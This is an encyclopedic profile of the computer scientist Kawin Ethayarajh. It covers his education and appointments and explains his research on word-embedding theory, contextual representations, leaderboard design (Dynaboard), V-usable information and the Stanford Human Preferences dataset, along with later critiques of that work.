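# Kawin Ethayarajh: career and research from Toronto and Stanford to the University of Chicago

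## Education, appointments, honors and stated aims

Kawin Ethayarajh is a computer scientist who works on language models, the programs behind chatbots, and on the data people supply to train and test them. Since July 2025 he has been Assistant Professor of Applied AI at the University of Chicago Booth School of Business. In his faculty profile, Booth singles out Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a large public dataset of people's preferences over pieces of text, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for training language models on feedback. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose studies of how people weigh gains and losses helped found behavioral economics. Ethayarajh did both projects as a doctoral student at Stanford. His earlier papers dealt with more basic questions, such as how programs represent words as numbers and what can be inferred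 about a program from its test score.

### Basic terms

A *word embedding* is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from the text around the word, so words that appear in similar sentences, such as "doctor" and "nurse", get similar vectors.

A *language model* is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It usually learns to do this by predicting the next word or word piece. After "the capital of France is", for example, a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

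Ethayarajh's prize-winning 2022 paper is about which test questions are hard for a model and why. Researchers compare models by their scores on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers, but a score alone doesn't show which questions were hard or explain the difficulty.

In AI, *alignment* in the broad sense means roughly getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. His work mostly concerns alignment in a narrower sense, which is training a language model on feedback so that its outputs are more useful, correct or acceptable to people. Much of this feedback is *preference data*, records of which of two responses to the same prompt somebody judged better. These records are expensive when a company has to pay people to read both responses. SHP avoids this expense by inferring preferences from Reddit users' votes. KTO needs no pairs, only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable"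 on a single response.

### From Toronto to Chicago

Ethayarajh studied computer science at the University of Toronto. His advisers there were Graeme Hirst, a computational linguist, and David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher, according to the speaker biography for *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, a talk he gave while at Stanford.

Chicago Booth lists only a BSc from Toronto for Ethayarajh, but his home page, in a version that postdates his move to Chicago, also lists an MSc. His adviser, Graeme Hirst, includes him among former students on his university page, with the entry "MSc thesis, 2019". Hirst's list is not an official record of degrees, but the simplest explanation is that Booth left out the MSc. Neither Booth nor Ethayarajh gives a year for the BSc.

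After Toronto, he did a PhD in computer science at Stanford under the computational linguist Dan Jurafsky. The alumni list on Stanford's *dan's lab* page dates the degree to 2024. While at Stanford, he also interned at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, and at Contextual AI, a company that Douwe Kiela co-founded. Kiela was later the senior author of the KTO paper.

As a student, Ethayarajh described his research in the talk biography as the "end-to-end evaluation" of language technology. He divided it into three kinds: evaluating the vectors inside a model, as in his 2019 paper on how much a word's representation depends on its context; evaluating data, as in the 2022 paper on the difficulty of datasets; and evaluating with people in mind, the purpose of Dynaboard, a platform for comparing models that he helped build in 2021. This description doesn't mention economics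 and is quite different from the one he gives now.

Ethayarajh traces SHP, his best-known dataset, to his evaluation research, specifically the 2022 framework for measuring dataset difficulty. KTO then addressed a related problem in training, namely what a model should learn from people's reactions to its output.

After Stanford, Ethayarajh was a postdoctoral fellow at Princeton Language and Intelligence, a research initiative at Princeton University. Booth appointed him while he was still there, and he started in Chicago in July 2025. His full title is Assistant Professor of Applied AI and Kathryn and Grant Swick Faculty Scholar.

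His post is in the business school rather than Chicago's computer science department, which is unusual for someone with his training but less so for Booth's current hiring. *New Faculty Advance AI*, Chicago Booth's 2025 announcement of his arrival, lists him as one of three new professors. Suproteem Sarkar, who has a Harvard doctorate in economics, trains language models for economic forecasting and studies how market participants perceive firms and technologies. Ted Sumers, a cognitive scientist then at the AI company Anthropic, was due to follow in the fall of 2026. Sumers mentions a new AI concentration at the school, so Booth was also expanding what it teaches.

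### Honors

The same talk biography is the source for the two Toronto scholarships in the table. Ethayarajh gives no date for the Canadian doctoral scholarship, but he held it during his PhD.

| Honor | Awarding body | Date |
|---|---|---|
| BMO National Scholar | University of Toronto | Toronto years |
| John H. Moss Scholar | University of Toronto | Toronto years |
| Postgraduate Scholarship, Doctoral (NSERC PGS-D) | Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada | Stanford years |
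| Facebook Fellowship, also called the Meta Fellowship | Facebook (now Meta) | 2021 |
| Outstanding Paper Award | International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) | 2022 |
| Spotlight paper | ICML | 2024 |

The Facebook and Meta fellowships are the same award. Facebook changed its name to Meta in 2021, the year Chicago Booth lists for the fellowship, and Ethayarajh still uses the old name for the award.

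*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* won a 2022 award from ICML, one of the main conferences in machine learning. Ethayarajh wrote the paper with Yejin Choi and Swabha Swayamdipta, both researchers in natural language processing. By his count, it was one of ten papers to receive the distinction out of 1,233 accepted. The award is the most significant honor listed here because it recognizes finished research, while the scholarships recognized his promise as a student.

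The 2024 spotlight is a lesser honor, which ICML gives without a prize to draw attention to papers that its reviewers rated highly. It went to the KTO paper, which Ethayarajh wrote with Winnie Xu, Niklas Muennighoff, Jurafsky and Kiela. He places the paper in the top 3.5%.

Booth also says that models with hundreds of millions of downloads have incorporated his work. The download count is a poor measure of how much any one dataset or method contributed to those models, because a modern language model draws on many of both.

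### Behavioral machine learning

Ethayarajh told Chicago Booth in 2025 that "machine learning is not a sterile industrial process," a phrase he also uses on his home page. Engineers call a computation hardware-bound when the hardware limits it, and can likewise call it software-bound. Ethayarajh adds a further limit, the behavior of the people and institutions around the machine. Workers write the training data, consumers react to the output, firms decide which models to deploy, and states act on all of them. A method that assumes these parties behave ideally will run into trouble when they don't.

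Ethayarajh calls research that accounts for this limit *behavioral machine learning*. Chicago Booth places it at the intersection of AI, economics and behavioral science. It uses formal models of behavior, mainly from economics, to design algorithms, tools and platforms "compatible with actual actors, not just idealized ones". The name is recent. At Princeton he still called the subject "behavior-bound machine learning", which is closer to the engineering analogy.

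He applies the idea to three stages in a model's life. For data, he starts from what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do a job, but the two want different things. The buyer of a dataset wants examples as varied as the real world, while a worker paid a fixed sum per example has reason to write simple ones quickly. Ethayarajh argues that datasets are therefore much easier than the problems they are supposed to represent, and that a model can do well on them without being able to do the real task.

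Ethayarajh criticizes alignment as monolithic because a developer takes one model, applies one method with one set of preferences, and serves the result to everybody. He wants more variety, and he looks to behavioral economics for a wider family of training methods for developers to choose from.

The third stage is evaluation. Firms will give up some accuracy for a model that uses less memory or is easier to control, so they often don't deploy the models that researchers rank highest. A ranking by accuracy alone is therefore of little use to most buyers. Dynaboard was an attempt to include these trade-offs when comparing models.

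This worry resembles the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relationships measured under one policy may fail under another because people change their behavior in response to the policy. Something similar may have happened with SHP, a dataset that used public comments and votes by Reddit users. Ethayarajh points out that within a year of its release, Reddit began licensing its data for AI training, in deals worth more than $200 million. The order of events does not prove that SHP influenced Reddit's decision, and other developers were using Reddit's text too. Still, by charging for data that used to be free, Reddit changed the conditions for making the next dataset.

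It is safer to describe Ethayarajh as one of several people shaping behavioral machine learning, with his own program within it, than as the field's sole founder. Chicago Booth credits him with introducing "a new paradigm", but the phrase "behavioral machine learning" was already in use. The machine learning conference NeurIPS held a workshop of that name in 2024, where the economist Sendhil Mullainathan gave an invited talk. In *Misunderstandings*, Mullainathan (2024) described two kinds of error, people misunderstanding algorithms and algorithms misunderstanding people, and argued that both have consequences for how developers should train models. He also gave a talk at Stanford titled *Behavioral Machine Learning* (2025) in May 2025, two months before Ethayarajh took up his post in Chicago.

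Part of that program is hard to dispute, since people write the data and press the feedback buttons, and firms care about cost. The bolder claim is that building a model of human behavior into a training method will improve the method. Behavioral economists have mostly described human biases, and when they gave advice, it was often about how to correct for them. Ethayarajh argues that the standard objectives for training on feedback already capture features of human judgment such as loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, although nobody designed them to. He thinks that incorporating human biases on purpose can produce better objectives.

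An experiment can show whether such an objective produces a better model. It is harder to show that the psychology caused the improvement, because a training method can also perform better for ordinary technical reasons.

His choice of a business school follows from the program. He told Chicago Booth that the field "demands cross-disciplinary dialogue" and that the university's strength in economics, law and the social sciences attracted him. He also hopes the benefits of AI will spread widely. He believes building AI with people in mind is the best way to create "a tide that ...", but he does not say how it would do so. He takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate it, either in his comments to Chicago Booth or on his home page.

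## Theory and tests of word embeddings

Ethayarajh's first papers, written at Toronto, were about word embeddings and did not involve economics. He usually derived mathematically what the vectors should look like, given the statistics of the text, and then checked the result on real data.

His main Toronto paper, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018), sets out conditions under which word analogies can be solved by adding and subtracting vectors. For example, if the vector for "man" is subtracted from the vector for "king" and the vector for "woman" is added, the nearest remaining word is often "queen". Nobody designed embeddings to do this. Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the usual form of the program word2vec, only learns to tell word pairs that occur close together in text from random pairs, and its training objective is non-linear,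 so there is no obvious reason why plain addition should work. The paper appeared in 2019 at ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics.

### When an analogy holds exactly

The theory starts from *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x) is the probability of word x, and p(x, y) is the probability of finding x and y within a few words of each other. PMI comes from information theory, which Ethayarajh used again in his 2022 work on V-usable information. The analogy paper adds a second term and calls the result *co-occurrence shifted PMI*:

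csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

If two words each have probability 0.001 and the pair has probability 0.00001, they occur together ten times as often as the 0.000001 expected by chance. Their PMI is log 10, or 2.30 in natural logarithms. Adding log 0.00001, which is -11.51, gives a csPMI of -9.21. Two rarer words with probability 0.0001 each and a pair probability of 0.0000001 have the same PMI, but their csPMI is -13.82 because csPMI also depends on how often the pair occurs.

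According to the theorem, "king is to queen as man is to woman" holds exactly when three conditions are met:

- csPMI(king, queen) = csPMI(man, woman)
- csPMI(king, man) = csPMI(queen, woman)
- the four words' rows in the table of co-occurrence statistics lie in one plane

If the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "man" to "woman", the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram, so its opposite sides have equal lengths and its corners lie in a plane. The proof therefore has to show that csPMI determines the distance between two word vectors.

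SGNS learns two vectors for each word, a word vector and a context vector for when the word is somebody else's neighbor. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg had shown in 2014 that, if training fits the data perfectly, the inner product of x's word vector and y's context vector is PMI(x, y) - log k, where k is the number of random pairs per real pair. (An inner product multiplies matching entries and adds them up.) But the distance between two words involves word vectors only. To get from one to the other, the proof assumes that every context vector is the word vector times a constant λ. The squared distance then becomes

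λ‖x - y‖² = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) - 2 PMI(x, y)

because log k cancels out. The first two terms depend on how often a word recurs near itself. If that probability has the same value ρ for every word, the equation simplifies to

λ‖x - y‖² = 2 log ρ - csPMI(x, y)

If two word pairs have the same csPMI, the words in each pair are the same distance apart, and a higher csPMI means a shorter distance. The four word vectors must also lie in a plane, because four points in a space of hundreds of dimensions can have equal opposite sides without forming a parallelogram. Even in a plane, they can form a bow tie. Ethayarajh excludes that case because the same direction would then have to mean both male-to-female and female-to-male.

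These are strong assumptions, and a later revision of the paper makes them more explicit. An embedding with a few hundred dimensions can't reproduce the full table of PMI values. Words don't all recur at the same rate either, although the revision reports a correlation of 0.825 between a word's frequency and how often it occurs near itself. The assumption involving the constant λ is probably the weakest. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, note that word and context vectors can't be identical for typical text, because the PMI table would then have no negative eigenvalues, and it does have some. For the same reason, one set of vectors can't be a scaled copy of the other.

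The developers of GloVe, another embedding method, had guessed that an analogy holds when p(w | king) / p(w | queen) equals p(w | man) / p(w | woman) for every word w in the vocabulary. In the same paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove this for SGNS, assuming a perfect fit but nothing about λ or ρ.

### Checks against Wikipedia

Ethayarajh and his coauthors trained SGNS vectors on Wikipedia and calculated csPMI from word counts in the same text. Across randomly chosen word pairs, the squared distance between vectors correlated at 0.502 with negative csPMI, or 0.514 after the vectors were scaled to equal length. Under the theorem's assumptions, the correlation would be 1. A correlation of 0.5 means that csPMI accounts for about a quarter of the variation in squared distance. This is decent evidence that distance tends to fall as csPMI rises, as the theorem predicts, but they did not check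 whether ordinary PMI would predict distance as well.

They then took 14 standard kinds of analogy and measured how much csPMI varied among the word pairs in each. If the theory is right, kinds with little variation should be easier to solve by vector arithmetic. The correlation between variance and accuracy was -0.70. Six of the 14 show the pattern and its exceptions:

| Analogy | Median co-occurrences per pair | csPMI variance | Accuracy |
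|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 3,436.5 | 0.345 | 95.4% |
| Plural nouns | 342.5 | 0.590 | 87.7% |
| Past tense | 444 | 1.022 | 65.1% |
| City and state | 4,483 | 2.979 | 74.4% |
| Opposites | 49 | 3.003 | 55.4% |
| Currencies | 19 | 4.008 | 9.2% |

The correlation depends heavily on currencies, and without them it weakens to about -0.57 over the other 13 kinds. Rare pairs also have both unreliable csPMI values and poorly fitted vectors, which alone could produce some of the correlation. The authors acknowledge the effect of rarity and use it to explain why currencies fail. The checks are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that equal csPMI is what makes analogies work in real embeddings.

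### Rival explanations

Allen and Hospedales explain analogies in terms of paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to appear around them. In their account, "queen" lands near king - man + woman because {king, woman} paraphrases {man, queen}. Their equation holds for any four words because it includes error terms, one for an imperfect paraphrase and others for statistical dependence within each set. An analogy works when these errors are small or cancel.

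They also criticized csPMI as lacking motivation and pointed out that equal opposite sides aren't enough to make a parallelogram in high dimensions. The plane condition resolves the second objection. Ethayarajh and colleagues replied that the paraphrase theory lacked systematic evidence.

Fournier and Dunbar (2021) tested the paraphrase theory in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* and found little support for it. In a 100-million-character sample of Wikipedia, only 16% of the required word sets, such as "king" with "woman", occurred together within a five-word window. For those that did, they ranked candidate paraphrases drawn from the 10,000 most frequent words, and the supposedly correct one typically ranked in the millions.

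Fournier and Dunbar also criticize csPMI. They doubt that the four words in an analogy lie in a plane, because the vectors joining the words in matching pairs are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more parallel than expected by chance. They also object to the standard analogy test, which Ethayarajh and colleagues used for their accuracy figures, because "queen" scores well partly due to its existing similarity to "king".

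A newer theory treats each word as a list of attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, each of which affects the surrounding words independently. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) shows that analogies follow from this. When the researchers erased the co-occurrences between paired words, such as "king" with "queen", analogy accuracy on Wikipedia data hardly fell. This is a problem for csPMI as a practical explanation, because csPMI(king, queen) depends on those counts. It does not refute the csPMI theorem, which assumes a perfect fit, whereas a compressed embedding can be largely unaffected by a few altered entries. But it suggests that the co-occurrence ratios across the whole vocabulary matter more than the two words' co-occurrence with each other.

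### Gender bias and sentence vectors

Embeddings also produce analogies such as "man is to woman as doctor is to nurse". In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) asked whether these come from the text or the embedding method. They measured how far a word's vector points along the direction from "man" to "woman", averaged over ten such pairs, and used the csPMI theory to calculate this value for vectors that reproduced Wikipedia's statistics perfectly.

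For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was about the same in the text (0.125) as in the vectors (0.119). For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. The female association of "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047, though "doctor" became less gendered. So the association is already in the text, and SGNS amplifies it for some words. The exact amounts depend on estimated constants, but these are less likely to explain the difference between the two groups, because the same constants apply to both.

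The paper also shows that the usual remedy for gender bias, subtracting the gender direction from a vector, is equivalent under ideal conditions to training on text that is unbiased with respect to the chosen word pairs. The guarantee covers only those pairs, which may be why other researchers could still sort "debiased" words by gender. The paper also proves that WEAT, a popular bias test, can overstate bias. With one word in each set, WEAT always reports the largest possible effect. It rates "door" as more male than "curtain" when the gender words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman".

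Averaging the vectors of a sentence's words gives a crude vector for the whole sentence. In 2017, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues improved on this by giving common words less weight and then removing a direction that all the sentences share. They derived the weights from a "random walk" model, in which a drifting topic generates words. In *Unsupervised Random Walk Sentence Embeddings*, Ethayarajh (2018) identified a flaw in this model, which makes words with longer vectors more probable, whatever they mean. He replaced the model's inner product with the angle between vectors, and derived a weight of a / (p(w) + a/2) for a word of probability p(w). With his value of a, 0.0012, a word that makes up 5% of the text gets a weight of about 0.02, and a very rare word gets almost 2. His method calculates a from the vocabulary and sentence length, so it doesn't need the labeled examples that the earlier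 method required to set it.

Ethayarajh's method beat Arora's by about 7.6% on average at judging whether sentences have similar meanings, and by 44.4% on its best task. When he trained classifiers on the sentence vectors, the advantage disappeared. The new weights alone improved scores by about 4.4%, less than the 6.7% from simply rescaling the word vectors, so the theory accounts for only part of the gain.

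### Vectors that depend on context

All these methods give "bank" one vector, whether the sentence is about money or a river. By 2019 researchers were replacing them with language models that compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, layer by layer. After moving to Stanford, Ethayarajh examined three of these models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019). The models are now of historical interest, but people still cite and dispute the paper's findings.

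He fed the models sentences in which the same words recur, such as one about a dog running on a road and another about a dog after some bacon. His main tool was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. He measured three things in every layer:

- *self-similarity*, the average cosine similarity between one word's vectors in different sentences
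- *intra-sentence similarity*, the average cosine similarity between a sentence's words and their mean
- *maximum explainable variance*, the share of the variation in a word's vectors that the best single fixed vector could explain

Ethayarajh adjusted each measure by subtracting its value for randomly chosen words, because the raw figures can be misleading. For example, a self-similarity of 0.95 is low if two random words score 0.99, since the word's vectors then differ from each other more than those of random words do.

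In almost every layer of all three models, the vectors occupied a narrow cone, a condition known as *anisotropy*. If vectors spread evenly in all directions, the cosine similarity between random words would average 0. In GPT-2 it averaged about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer.

Self-similarity fell in the higher layers, so the vectors there depend more on context. The vectors for words like "the" and "of" varied most, although these words have few meanings. This is good evidence that the models don't simply pick from a short list of dictionary senses. Within a sentence, the vectors for different words grew more alike in ELMo's upper layers and less alike in BERT's. In GPT-2, they were no more alike than those of random words.

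On average, a single fixed vector explained less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors. This is true of ELMo and BERT even without the correction, but for GPT-2 the uncorrected figure is about 30% in most layers and falls below 5% only after the correction. Later papers tend to omit this qualification, as *Shrink the longest* (2025) does. Even so, the fixed vectors that Ethayarajh extracted from BERT's first layer beat GloVe on most of the word benchmarks he tried.

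### The narrow cone after 2019

Later researchers have mostly confirmed the high similarities but argued about what they mean. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel proposed in 2021 that a few dominant dimensions could be the cause, and *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) repeats this explanation. If one entry is far larger than the others in every vector, all cosine similarities approach 1, even if the other entries vary freely. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) reports this pattern in a speech model, where the largest dimension exceeds the next by several orders of magnitude in every layer after the input. In such cases, "narrow cone" describes the similarities correctly but is a poor guide to how much information the vectors can hold.

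Ethayarajh suspected that anisotropy comes with contextualization itself. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), which examines both trained and untrained layers, attributes anisotropy to self-attention, the mechanism by which models like BERT and GPT-2 combine information from different words. But self-attention can't be the only cause, because anisotropy also appears in ELMo and Mamba, which don't use it. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found similarities of 0.9999 in Mamba, the newer of the two designs.

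Researchers also disagree about whether the cone is harmful. Ethayarajh suggested that penalizing it during training might improve models, and *Shrink the longest* still treats evenly spread vectors as desirable. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) cite work in which keeping or even increasing anisotropy was better, and other work showing that some measures of it are unreliable. Their own experiments link anisotropy to training, whose updates concentrate on a few directions that the model already uses to represent concepts.

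Anisotropy varies widely between current models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six large models and finds GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about 60 times more anisotropic than the next. The paper subtracts the average vector before comparing words, which serves much the same purpose as Ethayarajh's random-word correction.

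## Measuring datasets and benchmarks

Ethayarajh began objecting to ranking models by accuracy alone while he was at Stanford. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) directed this objection at leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared benchmark.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky used the economic idea of *utility*, the benefit a consumer gets from a product, to compare a leaderboard's ranking with a practitioner's preferences. They treated both the leaderboard and the practitioner as consumers of models. Extra accuracy benefits the leaderboard only when it moves a model past a rival, while a practitioner benefits from any gain in accuracy and also from a smaller or faster model. In their example, two simple models score 78% and 81% on a task and the best model scores 92%. A light model with 85% accuracy might suit many users, but researchers have little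 reason to build it because it won't top the leaderboard.

This opinion paper includes no survey of what practitioners want. It also concedes that developers were already building more efficient models without encouragement from leaderboards. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and retains 97% of its language ability. The paper proposes only that leaderboards require developers to report size, speed and energy use, and let users decide how much each matters.

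### Dynaboard

A year later, Ethayarajh helped build such a leaderboard with Kiela and others at Facebook AI and Stanford. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where developers upload their models rather than files of their answers. The platform runs every model on the same hardware and measures performance (accuracy or a similar score), speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. The fairness test changes "he" to "they", or "James" to "Jamal", and checks whether the model's answer changes. The robustness test does the same with typing errors and paraphrases. Both tests are crude, since a program that always gives the same answer scores 100 on each.

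To combine the five, Dynaboard converts everything into points of performance. It sorts the models by performance, takes each neighboring pair, and divides the difference in memory, say, by the difference in performance. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate. If it is half a gigabyte per point, each gigabyte saved is worth two points. The final *Dynascore* is a weighted average:

Dynascore = sum of (weight × measurement / exchange rate)

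By default, performance gets half the weight and each of the other four measurements gets an eighth. Users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

The exchange rate is based on the models developers built, so it may differ from the trade-off users would accept. It is also sensitive to near-ties in performance. In the published results for sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), the models RoBERTa and T5 differ by only 0.54 points in performance but by almost 5 gigabytes in memory, a ratio of about 9 gigabytes per point. The other five ratios are all below 3. The average of all six is about 2.4, so under the default weights a model has to use almost 10 gigabytes less memory to make up for one lost point of performance.

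The default ranking puts the five best sentiment models in the same order as a ranking by performance alone. When Ma and colleagues shifted weight to speed and memory, FastText, a much simpler program, replaced T5 in third place. They call the default rates a starting point, and the adjustable weights are the more useful part of the design.

### Information that a model can use

In the 2022 paper that won the ICML award, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta proposed using information theory to measure how hard a benchmark is. Researchers usually judge difficulty by how far the best model falls short of human performance. Ethayarajh worked on the paper during his Allen Institute internship.

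Shannon's *mutual information* measures how much the input reduces uncertainty about the answer, but it can't measure how difficult a dataset is for a real language model, because it ignores limits on computation. Suppose a dataset contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and somebody encrypts the reviews. The task becomes far harder for the model, but the mutual information stays the same because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt the text.

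Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) solved this problem in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* by restricting the observer to a chosen family of models, V. For example, V might be every model that can result from *fine-tuning* BERT (training it further on a particular task). Ethayarajh and his coauthors applied this framework to datasets and extended it to single examples.

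The framework measures uncertainty by the average of -log₂ p, where p is the probability a model gives to the correct answer. This is 0 bits if the model is certain and right, and 1 bit if it gives the right answer a probability of one half. The two quantities needed are the lowest averages that any model f in the family can approach, without the input (∅) and with it (X):

H_V(Y) = inf E[-log₂ f[∅](Y)]

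H_V(Y | X) = inf E[-log₂ f[X](Y)]

*V-usable information* is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y | X)

The more usable information a dataset contains for a model family V, the easier the dataset is for that family. If V includes every possible function, usable information equals Shannon mutual information. When V is more limited, processing the input, for example by decrypting it, can increase usable information, although it can't increase Shannon information.

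*Pointwise V-information* (PVI) is the corresponding measure for one example, with input x and correct answer y:

PVI(x → y) = -log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

In practice, a researcher calculates it in four steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on the inputs and their labels. This is g′.
2. Fine-tune another copy on the same labels with every input replaced by an empty string. This is g, which can learn only how common each label is.
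3. For each example in a separate test set, compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label.
4. Average the PVIs to estimate the dataset's V-usable information.

Suppose three labels are equally common, so g gives the correct one a probability of 1/3. If the input raises this to 0.9, the PVI is log₂(0.9 / 0.333), or 1.43 bits. If the input lowers it to 0.1, the PVI is -1.74 bits, and ignoring the input would have produced a better prediction. A negative PVI doesn't always mean a wrong answer. If a label is so common that g gives it 0.9 and the input lowers this to 0.6, the PVI is -0.58 bits, but the model still picks the right label.

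### What the measure found

The main test case was SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Given a premise such as "Two girls kissing a man", a model must decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The researchers removed or scrambled parts of the input, fine-tuned BERT again, and measured how much usable information was left. The table gives the average PVI in bits.

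| Correct label | Full input | Words shuffled | Hypothesis only | Premise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.032 |
| Neutral | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | -0.016 |
| Contradiction | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | -0.016 |

Shuffling the words removes only 5% to 8% of the information, although word order often decides what a sentence implies. The hypothesis alone provides about half of the information, although nobody should be able to tell whether a sentence follows from a premise they haven't seen. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses left clues, such as "nobody" and "not", which are strong signs of contradiction. Other researchers had already found such clues in SNLI, but PVI measures how strong they are. The result also supports Ethayarajh's later argument that paid workers produce datasets that are easier than the real task.

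A second dataset contains tweets labeled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither". The full text holds 0.724 bits of BERT-usable information. When the researchers deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, or 68%. Some reliance on these words is appropriate, because slurs are evidence of hate speech. But a model can score well with little more than a word list, and it may then miss hatred expressed in polite language. It may also label harmless speech offensive, because words common in African-American Vernacular English were strong predictors of that label.

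Very low PVIs can reveal mislabeled examples. CoLA labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and its ten hardest test items for BERT include "Cynthia chewed", which is labeled ungrammatical and has a PVI of -3.51. The researchers judged this and some of the others to be mislabeled. In a clearer case from SNLI, with a PVI of -7.90, an annotator marked "The woman is not laughing" as following from a premise about a woman laughing.

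PVI is more useful when models agree on which examples are hard. On SNLI, different models' PVIs had a correlation above 0.80, and examples that human annotators disagreed on tended to have lower PVIs. On CoLA, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.65, because the dataset has less usable information and the estimates are noisier. The measure is therefore least reliable on the datasets that models find hardest. The four models were also small and similar, so their agreement is weak evidence that larger models would agree.

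### Limits and later uses

An example's PVI depends on the dataset it belongs to and the family of models used to measure it. For example, "That was great!" may be easier to classify among restaurant reviews than among film reviews. The method also assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, and that fine-tuning finds the best model in the family. Frey and Ethayarajh note in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) that the second assumption isn't guaranteed to hold for large language models.

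The 2022 method needed a fixed set of labels, so it did not apply directly to open-ended text. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024), which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky co-wrote, extended it to such text by averaging the log-probabilities of all the word pieces in a reference answer. This works mathematically, but the calculation uses only one answer, and a question can have many good ones.

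Researchers have since applied PVI and its underlying theory beyond benchmarks. *The Gray Area* (2026) uses PVI to estimate how hard Reddit moderators' decisions are to predict from the text of a comment. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the theory to compare the internal representations of different models.

PVI's value for choosing training data is more doubtful. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) used PVI and four other difficulty scores to choose the hardest examples from three question-answering datasets, then fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on them. Random selection was often as good or better. The hardest examples tended to cover only part of the data, and accuracy fell as coverage got worse, with absolute correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. PVI also requires two full training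 runs before selection can begin, which may take more compute than the smaller dataset saves.

Zhang and colleagues had instead removed the hardest examples, dropping every pair with a negative PVI from a harmlessness preference dataset, which cut it from 43,000 pairs to 35,000. A model trained on the rest gave the better response a higher probability in 64.6% of test cases, compared with 60.4% for the full data and 60.7% after random removal. On a second dataset the gain was only half a point, and another measure of accuracy fell. The two studies are compatible, since many of the hardest examples may be wrong. *Quality over Quantity* (2025), which uses PVI to shrink training sets, likewise distinguishes an example's difficulty from its usefulness. On this evidence, PVI is better for finding bad data than for picking out the most instructive examples.

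Ethayarajh's latest use of the framework is closer to economics. Frey and Ethayarajh define a *mecha-nudge* as a change in how choices are presented that influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. They had GPT-5-mini, standing in for ChatGPT, make decisions about products on Etsy and measured how much usable information the listings contained about those decisions. Across more than six million listings, this amount rose by 0.143 bits after ChatGPT's release, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information people could use.

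The increase means that the agent's decisions became easier to predict from the text, not that it chose more products. The data are observational, so they can't show whether sellers were deliberately writing for AI. Still, the authors found no such change in a comparison set of regulated text, and the spread of AI-assisted writing did not explain the result.

### Stanford Human Preferences

Ethayarajh made the SHP dataset with Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Jurafsky. At release, it had 385,563 preferences from 18 Reddit forums on subjects such as cooking, engineering and law. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, credits the techniques of the 2022 paper, but the published selection rule uses only comment times, votes and simple filters.

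Each example in SHP is a post with a question or instruction and two comments that reply to it. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Scores alone are misleading because early comments have more time to collect votes. Suppose comment A appears at noon with a final score of 20, and comment B appears at two o'clock with a final score of 50. SHP includes this pair and labels B as the preferred comment. If A had the higher score, SHP would exclude the pair, since A's lead may come from its extra exposure. One line in the documentation states this rule backwards, and *Data Checklist* repeats the error, but the data fields confirm that the preferred comment is the later one. The post must also have a score of at least 10, and each comment at least 2.

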